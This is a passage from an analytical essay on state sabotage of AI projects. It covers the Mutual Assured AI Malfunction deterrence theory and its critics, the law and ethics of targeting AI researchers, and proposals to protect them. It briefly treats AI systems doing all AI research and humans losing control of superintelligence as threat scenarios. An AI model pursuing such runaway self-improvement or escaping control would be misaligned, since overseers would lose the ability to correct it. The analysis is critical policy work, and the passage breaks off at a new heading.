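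The war in Ukraine gives some idea of how much losing researchers slows research. Ganguli and Waldinger, in *War and Science in Ukraine*, found that the number of papers by Ukrainian scientists fell by about 10% after the Russian invasion, which also damaged 22% of the top universities. About 5% of the most prolific scientists were publishing with a foreign affiliation. A few attacks on AI researchers might be expected to have a smaller effect, but the comparison is uncertain because Ukraine has barred most men of fighting age from leaving, which may have limited the loss of researchers, and papers published soon after an invasion often report work done before it.

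People who leave may also come back. Rehman cites an estimate that over 100,000 IT specialists left Russia after it invaded Ukraine. Most went to Central Asia or to neighbours such as Georgia and Armenia, largely because Western countries would not give them visas. Russia has since persuaded many to return by offering cheap mortgages and exemption from the draft. An AI company or its government could make similar offers and spend far more on them.

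Fear can also make people work harder instead of leaving. Rehman quotes an account of how fear of dictators pushed the European refugees on the Manhattan Project to the limit of their endurance. Some AI researchers might respond the same way if they learned that a hostile state was trying to stop them. Others might conclude that their work was more dangerous than they had thought, and resign.

The victim's own government could do much of the damage to recruitment. After an attack, officials would look for insiders who had helped, and foreign-born engineers would be obvious suspects. Rehman reports that about 69% of Silicon Valley's technology workers are foreign-born, and that 16% of the workforce comes from China. He wants very strict vetting of Chinese- and Russian-born AI scientists, but warns against blanket discrimination. Qian's expulsion shows that a country can lose a leading scientist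 through its own suspicion, without any foreign attack.

Companies would probably become more secretive. They might publish less, keep teams apart and let fewer people see a whole project. Some of this would make a programme safer, but it would also slow the work, since engineers solve problems faster when they can ask anyone. In the life sciences, fields recovered from a scientist's death because outsiders brought in ideas from elsewhere, mostly without building on that scientist's work. A secretive programme keeps such newcomers out and depends more on the people it already has, so a second attack on its researchers could do more harm than the first.

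## Would the threat of sabotage hold back AI rivals?

A government might gain from sabotage without carrying it out, if its rivals slowed down to avoid an attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases its idea of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) on this possibility. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang headed the company Scale AI when the paper came out in March 2025. The name MAIM copies mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower dared to launch its nuclear weapons because the other could still have destroyed it in return.

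Their argument has four steps.

1. A rival's superintelligence would threaten other states' survival whether or not the rival could control it. A state in control might invent weapons that overcome nuclear deterrence, for instance by finding every submarine that carries nuclear missiles. A state that lost control would endanger everyone, including its allies.
2. States can sabotage each other's AI projects fairly easily, because training the most advanced models takes enormous data centres that are hard to hide or protect.
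3. States that fear for their survival will therefore threaten to sabotage any project that seems to lead to such a result, and will act if they have to.
4. Since every state knows this, none will dare to bid for a monopoly on superintelligence.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this position. They expect a stalemate that delays superintelligence, and they want it to last only until states can agree on safer arrangements and verify compliance. They were partly responding to a US congressional commission that proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI in 2024. They argued that China would not stand by while the United States pursued such a project.

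There is little historical support for the third step. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. Israel did bomb Iraq's reactor, but Iraq, unlike China and the United States, could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

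### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks on a ladder, with espionage at the bottom. Covert sabotage, which makes a project perform worse without revealing that anyone has interfered, comes next, followed by open cyberattacks that stop the work. Physical attacks on data centres or their power supply are higher still, though the authors think these are probably unnecessary. Broader hostilities, including threats against things unrelated to AI, are at the top.

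"Superintelligence Strategy" recommends that governments discuss the escalation ladder openly, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war, and that companies build large data centres far from cities. It puts stealing model weights on the same rung as covert sabotage, which makes sense if a state fears the gap between its own AI and its rival's, since either act could narrow that gap.

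### A change of wording

In the March 2025 version, the executive summary said that states seeking to survive "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects". By the 14 April version, this had become "may threaten to sabotage destabilizing AI projects for deterrence". The abstract still mentions preventive sabotage.

The difference matters because a threat deters only if the other side can avoid the punishment by changing its behaviour. If states sabotage any competing project, a government gains no safety by being careful and may as well race and defend itself. If they threaten only destabilising projects, it can keep its AI industry and avoid the dangerous work. The newer wording is closer to deterrence, while the older wording is closer to the campaign against Iran's centrifuges, which aimed to delay the programme.

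MAIM's proponents never fully settled on one meaning for the term. In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja replied to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, writing that capable nations would likely threaten sabotage, but also that MAIM "represents AI preemption" and that states would disrupt a project whenever they saw it as an imminent threat. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, complain that they can't tell whether the theory is a prediction or a recommendation. It seems to be both. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to attempt sabotage anyway, and recommend rules to make the attempts more orderly.

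### Can a rival see the danger coming?

The theory depends on states noticing when a rival is close to superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold doubts that they can. He points out that chips and data centres are the easiest things to count but may be poor measures of progress. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a model that needed much less computing than its American competitors, partly because of better algorithms. Senior American officials said it had surprised them. Arnold also worries that a breakthrough could come faster than intelligence services can work, and that a dozen or more laboratories are too many to watch closely.

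A government could see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud computing service, mistake this for a dash to superintelligence and attack. It could also miss a new method and do nothing while its rival won the race. Avoiding such mistakes requires spying, but agents looking for signs of danger can also steal secrets that would help their own country build superintelligence first, and the rival cannot tell which they are after.

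Hendrycks and Khoja accept most of this but say the problem lies with any race to superintelligence, not with MAIM in particular. They also think states could agree to inspections. The original paper proposes having an AI system examine a data centre and report only whether the centre is building a forbidden kind of model, so that the inspectors learn no secrets. Arnold replies that the tools for this don't exist yet and may come too late.

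Their reply is only partly convincing. Poor intelligence would make any race more dangerous. But a government that merely wants to keep up will waste some money if it overestimates its rival, while a government committed to sabotage may make the same mistake and attack a country that had done nothing threatening. Hendrycks and Khoja can say, probably rightly, that cyber forces will prepare such attacks whatever anyone's doctrine is. But leaders can still decide against an attack their forces have prepared, and that is harder once they have publicly threatened it.

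### Would a setback last long enough?

Wildeford and Delaney, writing as researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, note that a victim can rebuild a data centre or move its training elsewhere. Rehman and colleagues raised a deeper problem in their RAND commentary. A government loses its programme whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and is attacked. If the two outcomes are about equally bad, it has little reason to give in.

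A simple calculation shows how strong the threat would have to be. Let W be what a government would gain by reaching superintelligence first, K what the attempt costs, s the chance that sabotage stops it for good, and H any further harm the saboteur inflicts. Racing pays when

(1 − s) × W > K + s × H

Suppose, with invented numbers, that winning is worth 100 points, trying uses resources worth 10, and the saboteur does no harm beyond stopping the attempt. Racing is then worthwhile unless the chance of being stopped is above 90%. Few governments could convince a rival that the chance was that high, and none of the historical cases of sabotage comes close to it.

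Hendrycks and Khoja have two answers, both of which make deterrence more likely to work. First, a rival determined to race would have to spend heavily on protection, even if nobody ever attacked it. If this raises the cost of the attempt from 10 points to 30, the chance of being stopped needs to exceed only 70% to deter the rival. Second, the saboteur could escalate and threaten worse things than the loss of the project. If the cost stays at 10 points but the further harm is 40, the threshold falls to about 64%. But that further harm could also turn a dispute over AI into a war.

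They also claim less than the original paper did. They write that the theory can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence, because threats aimed at the riskiest methods would push a rival towards safer ones and slow it down. This is more believable than the claim that no state would dare to try to build superintelligence, but it means that a state relying on MAIM could still face a rival that has it.

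### Hidden and scattered projects

An AI project would be much harder to sabotage if its owner could bury it, hide it or spread it over many places. Wildeford and Delaney think improvements in distributed computing might allow this. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, which followed Hendrycks and Khoja's reply, Rehman's co-author Michael Mazarr says he doesn't believe that either the United States or China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

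Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. They estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and they think the delay and expense would make the owner lose its lead. For the longer term they propose arms control. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against missiles, since a country that felt safe from retaliation might be more willing to strike. States could similarly promise not to fortify their AI projects.

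Protecting AI projects against sabotage but not missiles may be the most dangerous case. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which also opposes an AI race, notes that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left. A worried government would then have to choose between doing nothing and bombing another country.

Mazarr thinks the comparison with the Cold War supports the opposite policy. Each superpower's cities were exposed, but enough of its weapons would survive a surprise attack to strike back, so neither side could gain by attacking first. Under MAIM, states would leave exposed the AI systems that would make them powerful, which gives a frightened rival a reason to attack early. Mazarr would rather have states disperse and protect their AI systems, and have both governments formally promise not to attack each other's. Frelinger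 and Mueller also emphasise resilience.

Hendrycks and Khoja find it unhelpful to judge MAIM by the conditions that made nuclear deterrence work, because MAIM relies on stopping a project before it succeeds, not on retaliating afterwards. That is fair, but it doesn't answer Mazarr's point about the incentive to attack early. Whatever doctrine governments adopt, data centre owners may weaken the threat of sabotage by spreading out their facilities, as the United Arab Emirates seemed ready to do when it reportedly considered splitting up its planned AI campus.

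### Where is the line?

Unlike a nuclear launch, which is unmistakable, AI progress comes in small steps. Wildeford and Delaney call this a problem of "salami slicing": if each step is only slightly more worrying than the last, a rival may never find the right moment to object. They also observe that training an AI model is normal business today, while firing missiles at a data centre is not. A threat to respond to training with missiles may therefore sound like a bluff.

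Hendrycks and Khoja do propose a line, which they call an intelligence recursion: AI systems carry out all AI research, with each generation designing the next. This might let one country pull far ahead quickly, and they think humans would be most likely to lose control at this point. David Abecassis, another critic, objected that a recursion could be over in days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months or years.

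The word "entirely" in their definition makes it hard to tell when a company has crossed the line. If Anthropic's figures on how much of its AI research its own model leads are roughly right, the company is moving towards that line, with no obvious moment at which a foreign government could say it had crossed it. Even at 90%, a company could truthfully say that people were involved, and an outsider could not easily check the share.

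Hendrycks and Khoja argue that precise red lines may not be necessary. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows how destructive the attack would have to be, and no rival seems willing to test the threshold. This vague threat may be working, though rivals may have other reasons for leaving the American power grid alone. But a vague threat is less likely to restrain an AI company. Anyone who blacks out a country knows they are attacking it, while a company may not realise that it is provoking anyone by giving its AI systems more of the research to do.

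### Could the threat start the war?

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that China would carry out a serious attack on an American AI project. In its 2018 review of nuclear policy, the first Trump administration said the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. This threat might deter Chinese leaders from attacking, if they would rather risk American dominance through AI, which may never come about, than risk nuclear war.

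Arnold is more worried that leaders would act. Each government might expect its rival to attack if superintelligence seems near, and decide to attack first. The RAND commentary warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which both sides study each other's laboratories almost to the point of paranoia.

Hendrycks and Khoja think the danger comes from superintelligence itself. In their view, a state that tries to gain complete dominance has already done something close to an act of war, and the states that threaten it with sabotage are defending themselves. They add that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or copying its rivals' work, so the possibility of limited sabotage could prevent a war.

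That last point is serious, because a government with no option between protest and war may choose war. The claim about self-defence is weaker. A state building superintelligence because it fears its rival will get there first also thinks it is defending itself, and neither side will stop just because the other calls it the aggressor. Hendrycks and Khoja are also vague about what follows if a rival protects its project and ignores every warning. They write that states could then "justifiably consider sober next steps", which sounds like military force.

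*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) works even if nobody can attribute an attack, because the risk of disruption is enough to deter a rival. But it also proposes small attacks to show a rival that it has gone too far, and disguised sabotage cannot send that signal.

The theory gives the least detail about what happens after one state has succeeded, which MAIM is meant to prevent. Burdette and Demelash thought an attack more likely at that point than before. Another RAND paper, whose abstract appears in *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, also examines how a state that had built AGI would respond to challengers.

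In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, former White House official Jacob Stokes recommends that the US government run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. He wants officials to consider options including strikes on Chinese data centres, but warns that these could lead to a general war. William Hartung, an arms analyst, called the idea of striking data centres over their possible future use "the height of recklessness".

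The coverage of Stokes's report is a small example of how such threats can be exaggerated in reporting. The report's summary recommends an exercise to test whether and how to intervene. But an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents is titled *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (OECD, 2026). A Chinese official who read only that entry could conclude that influential Americans were calling for an attack.

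Stokes also doubts the first step of the MAIM argument. He thinks AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because a country would still have to turn it into wealth and power, and he judges that AGI is not the guiding goal in China that it is in Silicon Valley. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, and sees little sign that either government believes a decisive moment is close. A government that doesn't fear such a moment has no strong reason to sabotage anyone and no reason to take a rival's threat of sabotage seriously. If Stokes and Mazarr are right, MAIM may be less dangerous and less useful than its proponents think.

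### Why the case for racing defeats itself

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman made a related argument in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), a few months before the MAIM paper appeared. They argue that the case for an American race to superintelligence needs two premises: superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and governments are rational and understand this. If both are true, China and Russia would understand it too, would see an American project as a threat to their existence, and might attack it before it was finished.

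Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons why rivals might not attack an American superintelligence project. The rivals might not realise what superintelligence means, but this contradicts the second premise. The United States might keep the project secret, but Katzke and Futerman think it would be too big to hide. Or the rivals might believe they could win the race themselves, in which case an American victory is in doubt. Katzke and Futerman add that non-nuclear options could make an attack more likely, since leaders might hope to keep the war limited.

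Racing would also be dangerous for the winner, in their view. An AI able to defeat the armies of great powers would threaten its own makers if they lost control of it, and anyone who did control it would have enormous power at home. They conclude that governments face a trust dilemma, where each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too, and not a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

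Whether trust can help depends on how bad winning the race would be. Suppose, using invented scores, that a state gets 4 points if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race, and 1 if it holds back while the other races. It should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same, and race otherwise. If racing alone were worth 5 points instead of 3, it should always race. Many officials who favour a race probably do not accept Katzke and Futerman's view of how bad winning would be.

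Katzke and Futerman's argument applies only to people who hold both premises. They acknowledge that someone who expects AI to bring gradual economic gains can favour strong competition with China without falling into the trap. They have nearly the same fears as Hendrycks and colleagues, and both groups think that a bid for monopoly invites attack. They differ mainly over what should hold states back. Katzke and Futerman rely on an agreement that inspectors could verify, but Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would accept one without the threat of sabotage behind it.

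### Does the theory cover attacks on people?

Hendrycks and colleagues do not propose killing, kidnapping or injuring researchers, and no rung of their ladder involves it. In the chapter on deterrence, they discuss people mostly as sources of information or as insiders whom a foreign service might use or blackmail. They also mention that states could collect information about scientists' professional activities. Their advice to build data centres away from cities suggests that they want to limit casualties from any attack. Hendrycks and Khoja's reply to critics doesn't discuss violence against researchers either.

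They don't rule it out, though. The top of the ladder includes threats against things unrelated to AI, and they set no limit on what those might be. Hendrycks and Khoja also compare MAIM with the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear development. They published that comparison three months after Israel openly killed eleven Iranian scientists in the same conflict, and they did not say whether their theory would permit such killings. A government that accepted their premise that its survival was at stake could easily conclude that the theory did permit them.

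The theory gives a government little reason to target people. It is about stopping a large project quickly, and the evidence suggests that a big company would recover from losing a few researchers. A killing would also undermine the purpose of the ladder, which is to let rivals interfere with each other's machines without starting a war. But Hendrycks and colleagues never make this argument, and they could easily have stated that researchers are off limits.

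### What the 2026 attacks add

The 2026 strikes on data centres in the Gulf and Tehran support the theory's claim that states can easily hit data centres, but they are not evidence that states attack to stop a rival from building superintelligence. Iran struck the Gulf data centres in retaliation during a war, and nobody has shown why the attackers in Tehran chose Sharif University.

The theory's central prediction is harder to test, because an absence of attacks could mean either that MAIM works or that governments aren't worried about superintelligence. Better evidence would be a government that gave up or slowed an AI project because it feared sabotage, but there is no known case of that. The closest test was in the Gulf, where Microsoft promised to invest despite the attack and Iran's threats of more.

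## What restrains governments, and what could protect researchers?

Hendrycks and colleagues did not rule out attacks on researchers, but existing law already forbids most of them. In peacetime a government has almost no lawful way to kill another country's scientists. In wartime the law depends on what the scientist does, and lawyers have disagreed for decades about whether a government may target those who design weapons. Frightened governments have broken these rules, so researchers cannot rely on law alone.

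### Scientists in wartime

Armies at war may attack soldiers and military objects but not civilians. This rule is in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Countries that never ratified the protocol, including the United States, Israel and Iran, must still follow the rule because it is customary international law. Civilians lose this protection only "for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities", and the protocol does not define "a direct part".

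In 2009 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, proposed a test for when civilians take a direct part in hostilities. Their act must be likely to harm the enemy's forces or to kill or injure protected people, the harm must follow in a single causal step, and the purpose must be to help one side against the other. Firing a missile passes this test. Designing one usually doesn't, because other people still have to build it and decide to launch it. The experts whom the ICRC consulted generally agreed that weapons scientists remain protected civilians. Some doubted that this could hold in extreme cases where one civilian's expertise might decide a war, such as the nuclear experts of the Second World War.

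Hays Parks, who headed the US Army's international law branch, was much more willing to treat scientists as targets. In *Memorandum of Law*, Parks (1989) offered the rule of thumb that a civilian may be open to attack if the government exempts them from military service because they are more useful to the war effort in their civilian job. His "prime example" was civilian scientists in key positions in a vital weapons programme. Civilians made up more than 90% of the Manhattan Project's staff, and Parks thought their work had made them legitimate targets.

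He also cited the Allied raids on Peenemünde, the German rocket centre, and wrote that killing scientists there mattered as much as destroying missiles. He dated the raids to September 1944, but the one that best fits his description took place in August 1943, when British bombers aimed at the staff's housing as well as the workshops. They killed Walter Thiel, a leading engine designer, and several hundred foreign labourers in a nearby camp.

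Parks conceded that experts disagreed on how far a civilian must take part in a war to become a target, and that no treaty settled the question. He thought governments had generally drawn the line as a matter of policy rather than law, and he stated that his memorandum was not official policy. He wrote it to help revise an army manual. According to notes added in 2002 to the Department of the Army's *Executive Order 12333 and Assassination* (1989), a reprint of the same text, that project grew into a manual for all the services. The version the Pentagon published in 2015 does not count work in a munitions factory far from the fighting as direct participation. But under the same manual, commanders are also to consider how much an activity matters to the war effort, which leaves room for Parks's view.

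Frazier cites Parks as concluding that attacks on key weapons scientists would breach the limits on assassination, but Parks concluded that in wartime they would not. Anyone who relies on Frazier's account will overestimate how much protection American military lawyers think scientists have.

### An engineer with two customers

Suppose an engineer works for a company that sells the same AI model to the public and to an army. Under the ICRC's test, her work on the general model is far from taking a direct part in hostilities, since most customers use it for tasks such as writing letters and making spreadsheets, and the army still has to adapt it and decide how to use it. If she customises the model to sort drone footage, she is closer to taking a direct part, but she resembles a weapons designer, whom most of the ICRC's experts would consider protected from attack. If she sits with an army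 unit during a war and runs the system that selects targets for that night's strikes, she is taking a direct part, and the enemy may lawfully attack her while she does so.

An appendix that Parks used divides civilian contributions in a similar way. One group of experts distinguished military operations from the "military effort", meaning activities useful in attack or defence that do not directly cause damage, and from the "war effort", meaning anything that helps to defeat the enemy. The general model would be part of the war effort at most, and the footage tool would be part of the military effort. The experts did not agree on where immunity should end.

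Parks's rule of thumb could give a much harsher answer. A wartime government that expected AI to decide the war would probably exempt most of the company's research staff from conscription, including people who had never worked on a military contract. Parks presumably didn't mean to expose them all to attack, because his example was a weapons programme. But the rule depends on how highly a government values someone's work, so it works badly for a technology that governments value for almost everything.

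A data centre can itself become a lawful target through military use, as RUSI noted of the Gulf strikes. Parks thought civilians who work inside a military target accept the risk while they are there. Under the protocol, the attacker still has to count them as civilians when judging whether the expected harm is excessive. An attack on the computers in an engineer's office might therefore be lawful even if it killed her, but aiming a bomb at her flat would be a crime.

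### Law in peacetime

Parks was far stricter about peacetime. He wrote that citizens, whether private individuals or public figures, "are entitled to immunity" from intentional violence by another nation's agents. He counted the murder of a private person for political purposes as assassination, citing Georgi Markov, a Bulgarian defector whom Bulgarian agents poisoned in London in 1978. By this reasoning, secretly killing even an obscure AI researcher to slow a rival would be assassination.

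A government that kills someone on another country's territory violates that country's sovereignty and, in many lawyers' view, the UN Charter's ban on the use of force. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids arbitrary killing, although the United States has long argued that the covenant doesn't bind it outside its own territory. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for the fatal poisoning of Alexander Litvinenko, a former Russian security officer, in London in 2006, and awarded his widow €100,000. Russia denied any part in the killing and rejected the ruling.

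The law on sabotage is less clear. Blowing up a laboratory is a use of force, but corrupting a training run may cause no physical damage. In 2018 the British attorney general said he was not persuaded that international law contains a separate rule against violating sovereignty in cyberspace. France and the Netherlands think it does. Spoiling a rival's calculations, as the makers of fast16 tried to do, is therefore easier to defend legally than shooting an engineer in peacetime.

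The attacker would probably claim self-defence. The UN Charter allows a state to defend itself if an armed attack occurs, and many governments accept a right to act just before an attack that is clearly about to happen. Few accept it against a danger that is years away. Israel claimed self-defence when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. The Security Council condemned the raid unanimously, with the United States voting in favour, but imposed no sanctions. The claim would be weaker for an attack on AI research, because the danger that a model might someday make a rival dominant is more remote than the danger of a reactor producing plutonium.

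Parks also recognised self-defence against a "continuing threat", which the United States used to justify bombing Libya in 1986. His peacetime cases involved people or governments that had already used violence, and he described the groups he had in mind as well-financed paramilitary organisations. His closing summary is looser, covering a terrorist "or other organization whose actions pose a threat" to American security, and a determined official could try to apply it to a foreign laboratory.

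### The American ban on assassination

In 1976 President Gerald Ford issued an order forbidding government employees to engage in "political assassination". *Assassination Ban and E.O. 12333* (Bazan, 2002) attributes the order to concern about alleged abuses by the intelligence agencies, including CIA plots against Fidel Castro. President Carter removed the word "political" and extended the ban to anyone acting on the government's behalf, so that an agency could not avoid it by hiring a criminal. President Reagan kept Carter's wording in *Executive Order 12333* of 1981, and later presidents left the ban in place.

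The ban has large gaps. None of the orders defines assassination, and a president can change an executive order without asking Congress. The ban also covers only killing, not kidnapping, threats or sabotage. Parks thought the ban's purpose was to stop individual agents or agencies from acting on their own against foreign officials, and to make clear that the United States did not condone assassination. He did not think it limited a president acting in lawful self-defence.

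Before a covert operation, the American president must also sign a written finding that it supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. The administration must report the finding to the intelligence committees of Congress, though in extraordinary circumstances it can tell only eight senior members. A finding cannot authorise anything that would break the Constitution or an American statute, but the law has no such rule for treaties. Congress tightened these rules in 1991, partly because Reagan had signed a finding after the CIA had already helped with an arms shipment to Iran.

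The committees cannot veto an operation, but they can object, and they control the money. The procedure also requires the president to sign the decision, which makes it harder for aides to protect the president by keeping quiet, as Poindexter did. Because the process is secret, outsiders can't tell how many operations it has stopped.

Israel has no comparable public ban. In a 2006 case about killing Palestinian militants, its Supreme Court ruled that the army needs well-founded information about the target, may not kill someone it could reasonably arrest, and must investigate afterwards. The judges also said that a person who gives militants general strategic analysis or logistical support does not take a direct part in hostilities. A scientist working on a weapon that does not yet exist seems even further from the fighting. But the case concerned the occupied territories, and the ruling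 did not prevent the killings in Iran.

### How much have the rules mattered?

The American ban is hard to judge because it may have forbidden something the United States rarely did. Wellerstein knew of no certain Cold War killing of a nuclear scientist by any state, so the absence of a proven American case after 1976 doesn't show that the ban worked. When American leaders badly wanted to kill someone, they found a way to argue that the ban did not apply. American aircraft bombed the compound of Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, in 1986, and an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in Baghdad in 2020. Both administrations claimed self-defence.

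Tobey expects the same with weapons scientists. He thinks a government that believes its existence is at stake will let that fear override law and ethics, though he says he is predicting this, not defending it. The cases in earlier sections mostly support his prediction. Poznansky's evidence suggests that the ban on force led the United States to hide its interventions more than to give them up.

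Ordinary criminal law may have done more than international law to restrain governments. Israel's campaign against the engineers in Egypt collapsed after two arrests in Switzerland, which did not require anyone to settle a question of international law. But a state can get its agents back. In 2021 a German court sentenced Vadim Krasikov to life imprisonment for shooting a Chechen exile in Berlin and found that Russian authorities had ordered the killing, which Russia denied. Germany released him in a prisoner exchange in 2024, and President Putin met him at the airport.

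Law does make an attack harder and riskier. It gives allies a reason to object, police a reason to investigate, and officials who dislike an operation respectable grounds for refusing to take part. That might be enough to stop a government that is only moderately worried about a rival's AI, but there is little evidence in the record that it would stop one that expected to lose its independence.

### Are weapons scientists fair targets?

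Many people feel that someone who builds a terrible weapon for a terrible regime has less claim to safety than a bystander. The philosopher Jeff McMahan developed a version of this idea in *Killing in War* (2009), arguing that people become liable to defensive harm when they are morally responsible for a wrongful threat, whether or not they wear a uniform. On that view, a physicist who willingly builds a bomb for an aggressor could be more liable than a frightened conscript. Michael Walzer took a narrower position in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He thought an army could attack munitions workers in their factories, because they make what soldiers need to fight, but not in their homes. He thought it could not attack farmers, because they make what everyone needs to live.

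McMahan's view permits an attack on a researcher only if the threat is wrongful, the researcher is responsible for it, and the harm is necessary and proportionate. An attacker has to know all this about a particular person in a secret programme. The Allies misjudged even Heisenberg, whom some of them knew personally, and historians still argue about his intentions. Tobey notes that a scientist's importance also changes as a programme matures, so the technicians who run the machines may eventually matter most. He adds that nuclear scientists pose no immediate threat of violence and presumably obey their own country's laws.

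The case is even weaker for AI. A bomb designer almost certainly knows what a bomb is for, but someone who makes a language model better at reasoning cannot know whether it will mostly help students, drug companies or generals, because that depends on other people's decisions. The researcher's government may also never intend to use the technology against anyone.

A serious reply is that many researchers believe the technology could be catastrophic and build it anyway. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) cites a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance that AI able to outperform people at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. But knowing that a technology is risky does not make someone responsible for a wrongful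 attack. Some of these researchers work on making AI safer, and others think, perhaps rightly, that their resignation would change nothing. If they are right, killing them would change nothing either, so it could not be necessary.

Very large stakes do not overcome these objections, because nobody can accurately estimate how much killing a researcher would raise or lower the risk of disaster. The result of such a calculation mostly reflects how frightened the person doing it already is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that killing one researcher had a one in 2,000 chance of preventing a disaster that would kill ten million people. On average, the killing would save 5,000 lives. But the victim's government could respond by hurrying, hiding its work or cutting back on safety. If that raised the risk of the disaster by one in 2,000, the expected benefit would disappear.

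The attacker also has to accept the same rule for its own scientists. Tobey thinks the world would become more dangerous and less just if every country felt entitled to kill foreigners who improve their own country's military capabilities. Both sides in an AI race could sincerely use McMahan's argument to justify attacking each other's researchers.

### What protection would cost

Frazier's most ambitious proposal is a programme modelled on American witness protection, in which the US Marshals Service guards witnesses, relocates them and usually gives them new identities. He doubts that AI experts would agree to change their names, and suggests that the government could instead offer to move a researcher who works remotely from a rural area to a city with more police. Moving would have to be voluntary, because Americans have a constitutional right to travel and live where they like. Frazier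 also recognises that putting many experts in a few cities would make them easier to find.

He says witness protection costs a little over $80,000 a year per person, and he expects it to cost more for people who keep their names. It would probably cost much more, since witnesses are safe mainly because nobody knows where they are, while a researcher who publishes and speaks at conferences would need guards. Keeping one guard on duty at all times takes 168 hours of work a week, or more than four full-time jobs. At an assumed $100,000 per job, that is about $420,000 a year for one researcher, and $84 million for a team of 200, the size of DeepSeek's. AI companies could afford this, but researchers and their families might be less willing to live with it.

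Frazier also suggests that the government subsidise companies that improve their employees' security. Laboratories already check badges and backgrounds, and he thinks better protection could help them attract staff. This raises fewer civil liberties problems, because the employer provides the protection and the employee can leave. It would also help against people who act alone, since a guard does not need to know whether an arsonist works for a foreign government. Smaller companies need the subsidy most, since the largest ones can hire bodyguards for their leaders without help.

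His last proposal is for laboratories to share information with the FBI, the Secret Service and the Department of Homeland Security. Senior staff would report planned trips abroad, worrying emails and suspicious activity. This takes few resources and is probably useful, because a common channel would let people learn sooner about tricks like TA419's fake invitations.

But the channel would also give the police a record of where private citizens, many of them immigrants, travel and who writes to them. The FBI investigates espionage as well as threats, so a Chinese-born engineer who reported an odd message from a former classmate could end up as a suspect. Frazier acknowledges that the scheme depends on researchers trusting officials not to misuse the information. He proposes consulting the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, but that is a weak guarantee because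 President Trump had dismissed its three Democratic members some months before Frazier wrote.

A formal protection programme could also create a legal risk. The government would have to decide which researchers were vital to national security, and Frazier leaves open who would qualify. An enemy that followed Parks's rule of thumb could use the government's list to argue that the people on it were lawful targets in a war. Subsidies for ordinary workplace security avoid this risk because they treat staff as employees who need protection, not as national assets.

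### When the danger comes from the researcher's own government

Frazier warns about state protection through the story of Nikolai Vavilov, a Soviet plant geneticist who travelled the world to study crops at a time when famine was common in his country. By 1929 the Soviet government was recording his activities because it feared he was conspiring with its political opponents. Officials seized him on a collecting trip in 1940. A court sentenced him to death, and although the sentence was later commuted, he died in prison in 1943, badly malnourished. Stalin also supported Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics and dominated Soviet biology until the 1960s. The Soviet government did more damage to the country's genetics research than any foreign attack did.

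Nothing so extreme has happened to AI researchers, but governments have begun to treat them somewhat like property. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials reportedly worried that the travellers might reveal secrets, or that the Americans might detain one as a bargaining chip. The worry about detention had some basis, since Canada had arrested Meng Wanzhou, a senior executive at the Chinese company Huawei, at American request in 2018. The Information, a technology news site, reported that some DeepSeek employees also had to hand over their passports.

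These reports relied largely on unnamed sources, and the rules may have changed since. If they are accurate, they show how hard it is to separate protection from control. Withholding a researcher's passport reduces the risk of arrest abroad, but it also stops the researcher from taking a foreign job, which may be what the government wants. The United States did something similar to Qian Xuesen. Before expelling him in 1955, it kept him from leaving the country for about five years, partly because of what he knew.

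A programme is more likely to serve the researcher if joining and leaving are voluntary and its officials have no say over where the researcher works next. Frazier's relocation scheme meets both conditions on paper. After a successful attack, though, officials and employers would probably press researchers to join, and refusing could look disloyal, especially for someone born abroad.

### Promises between rivals

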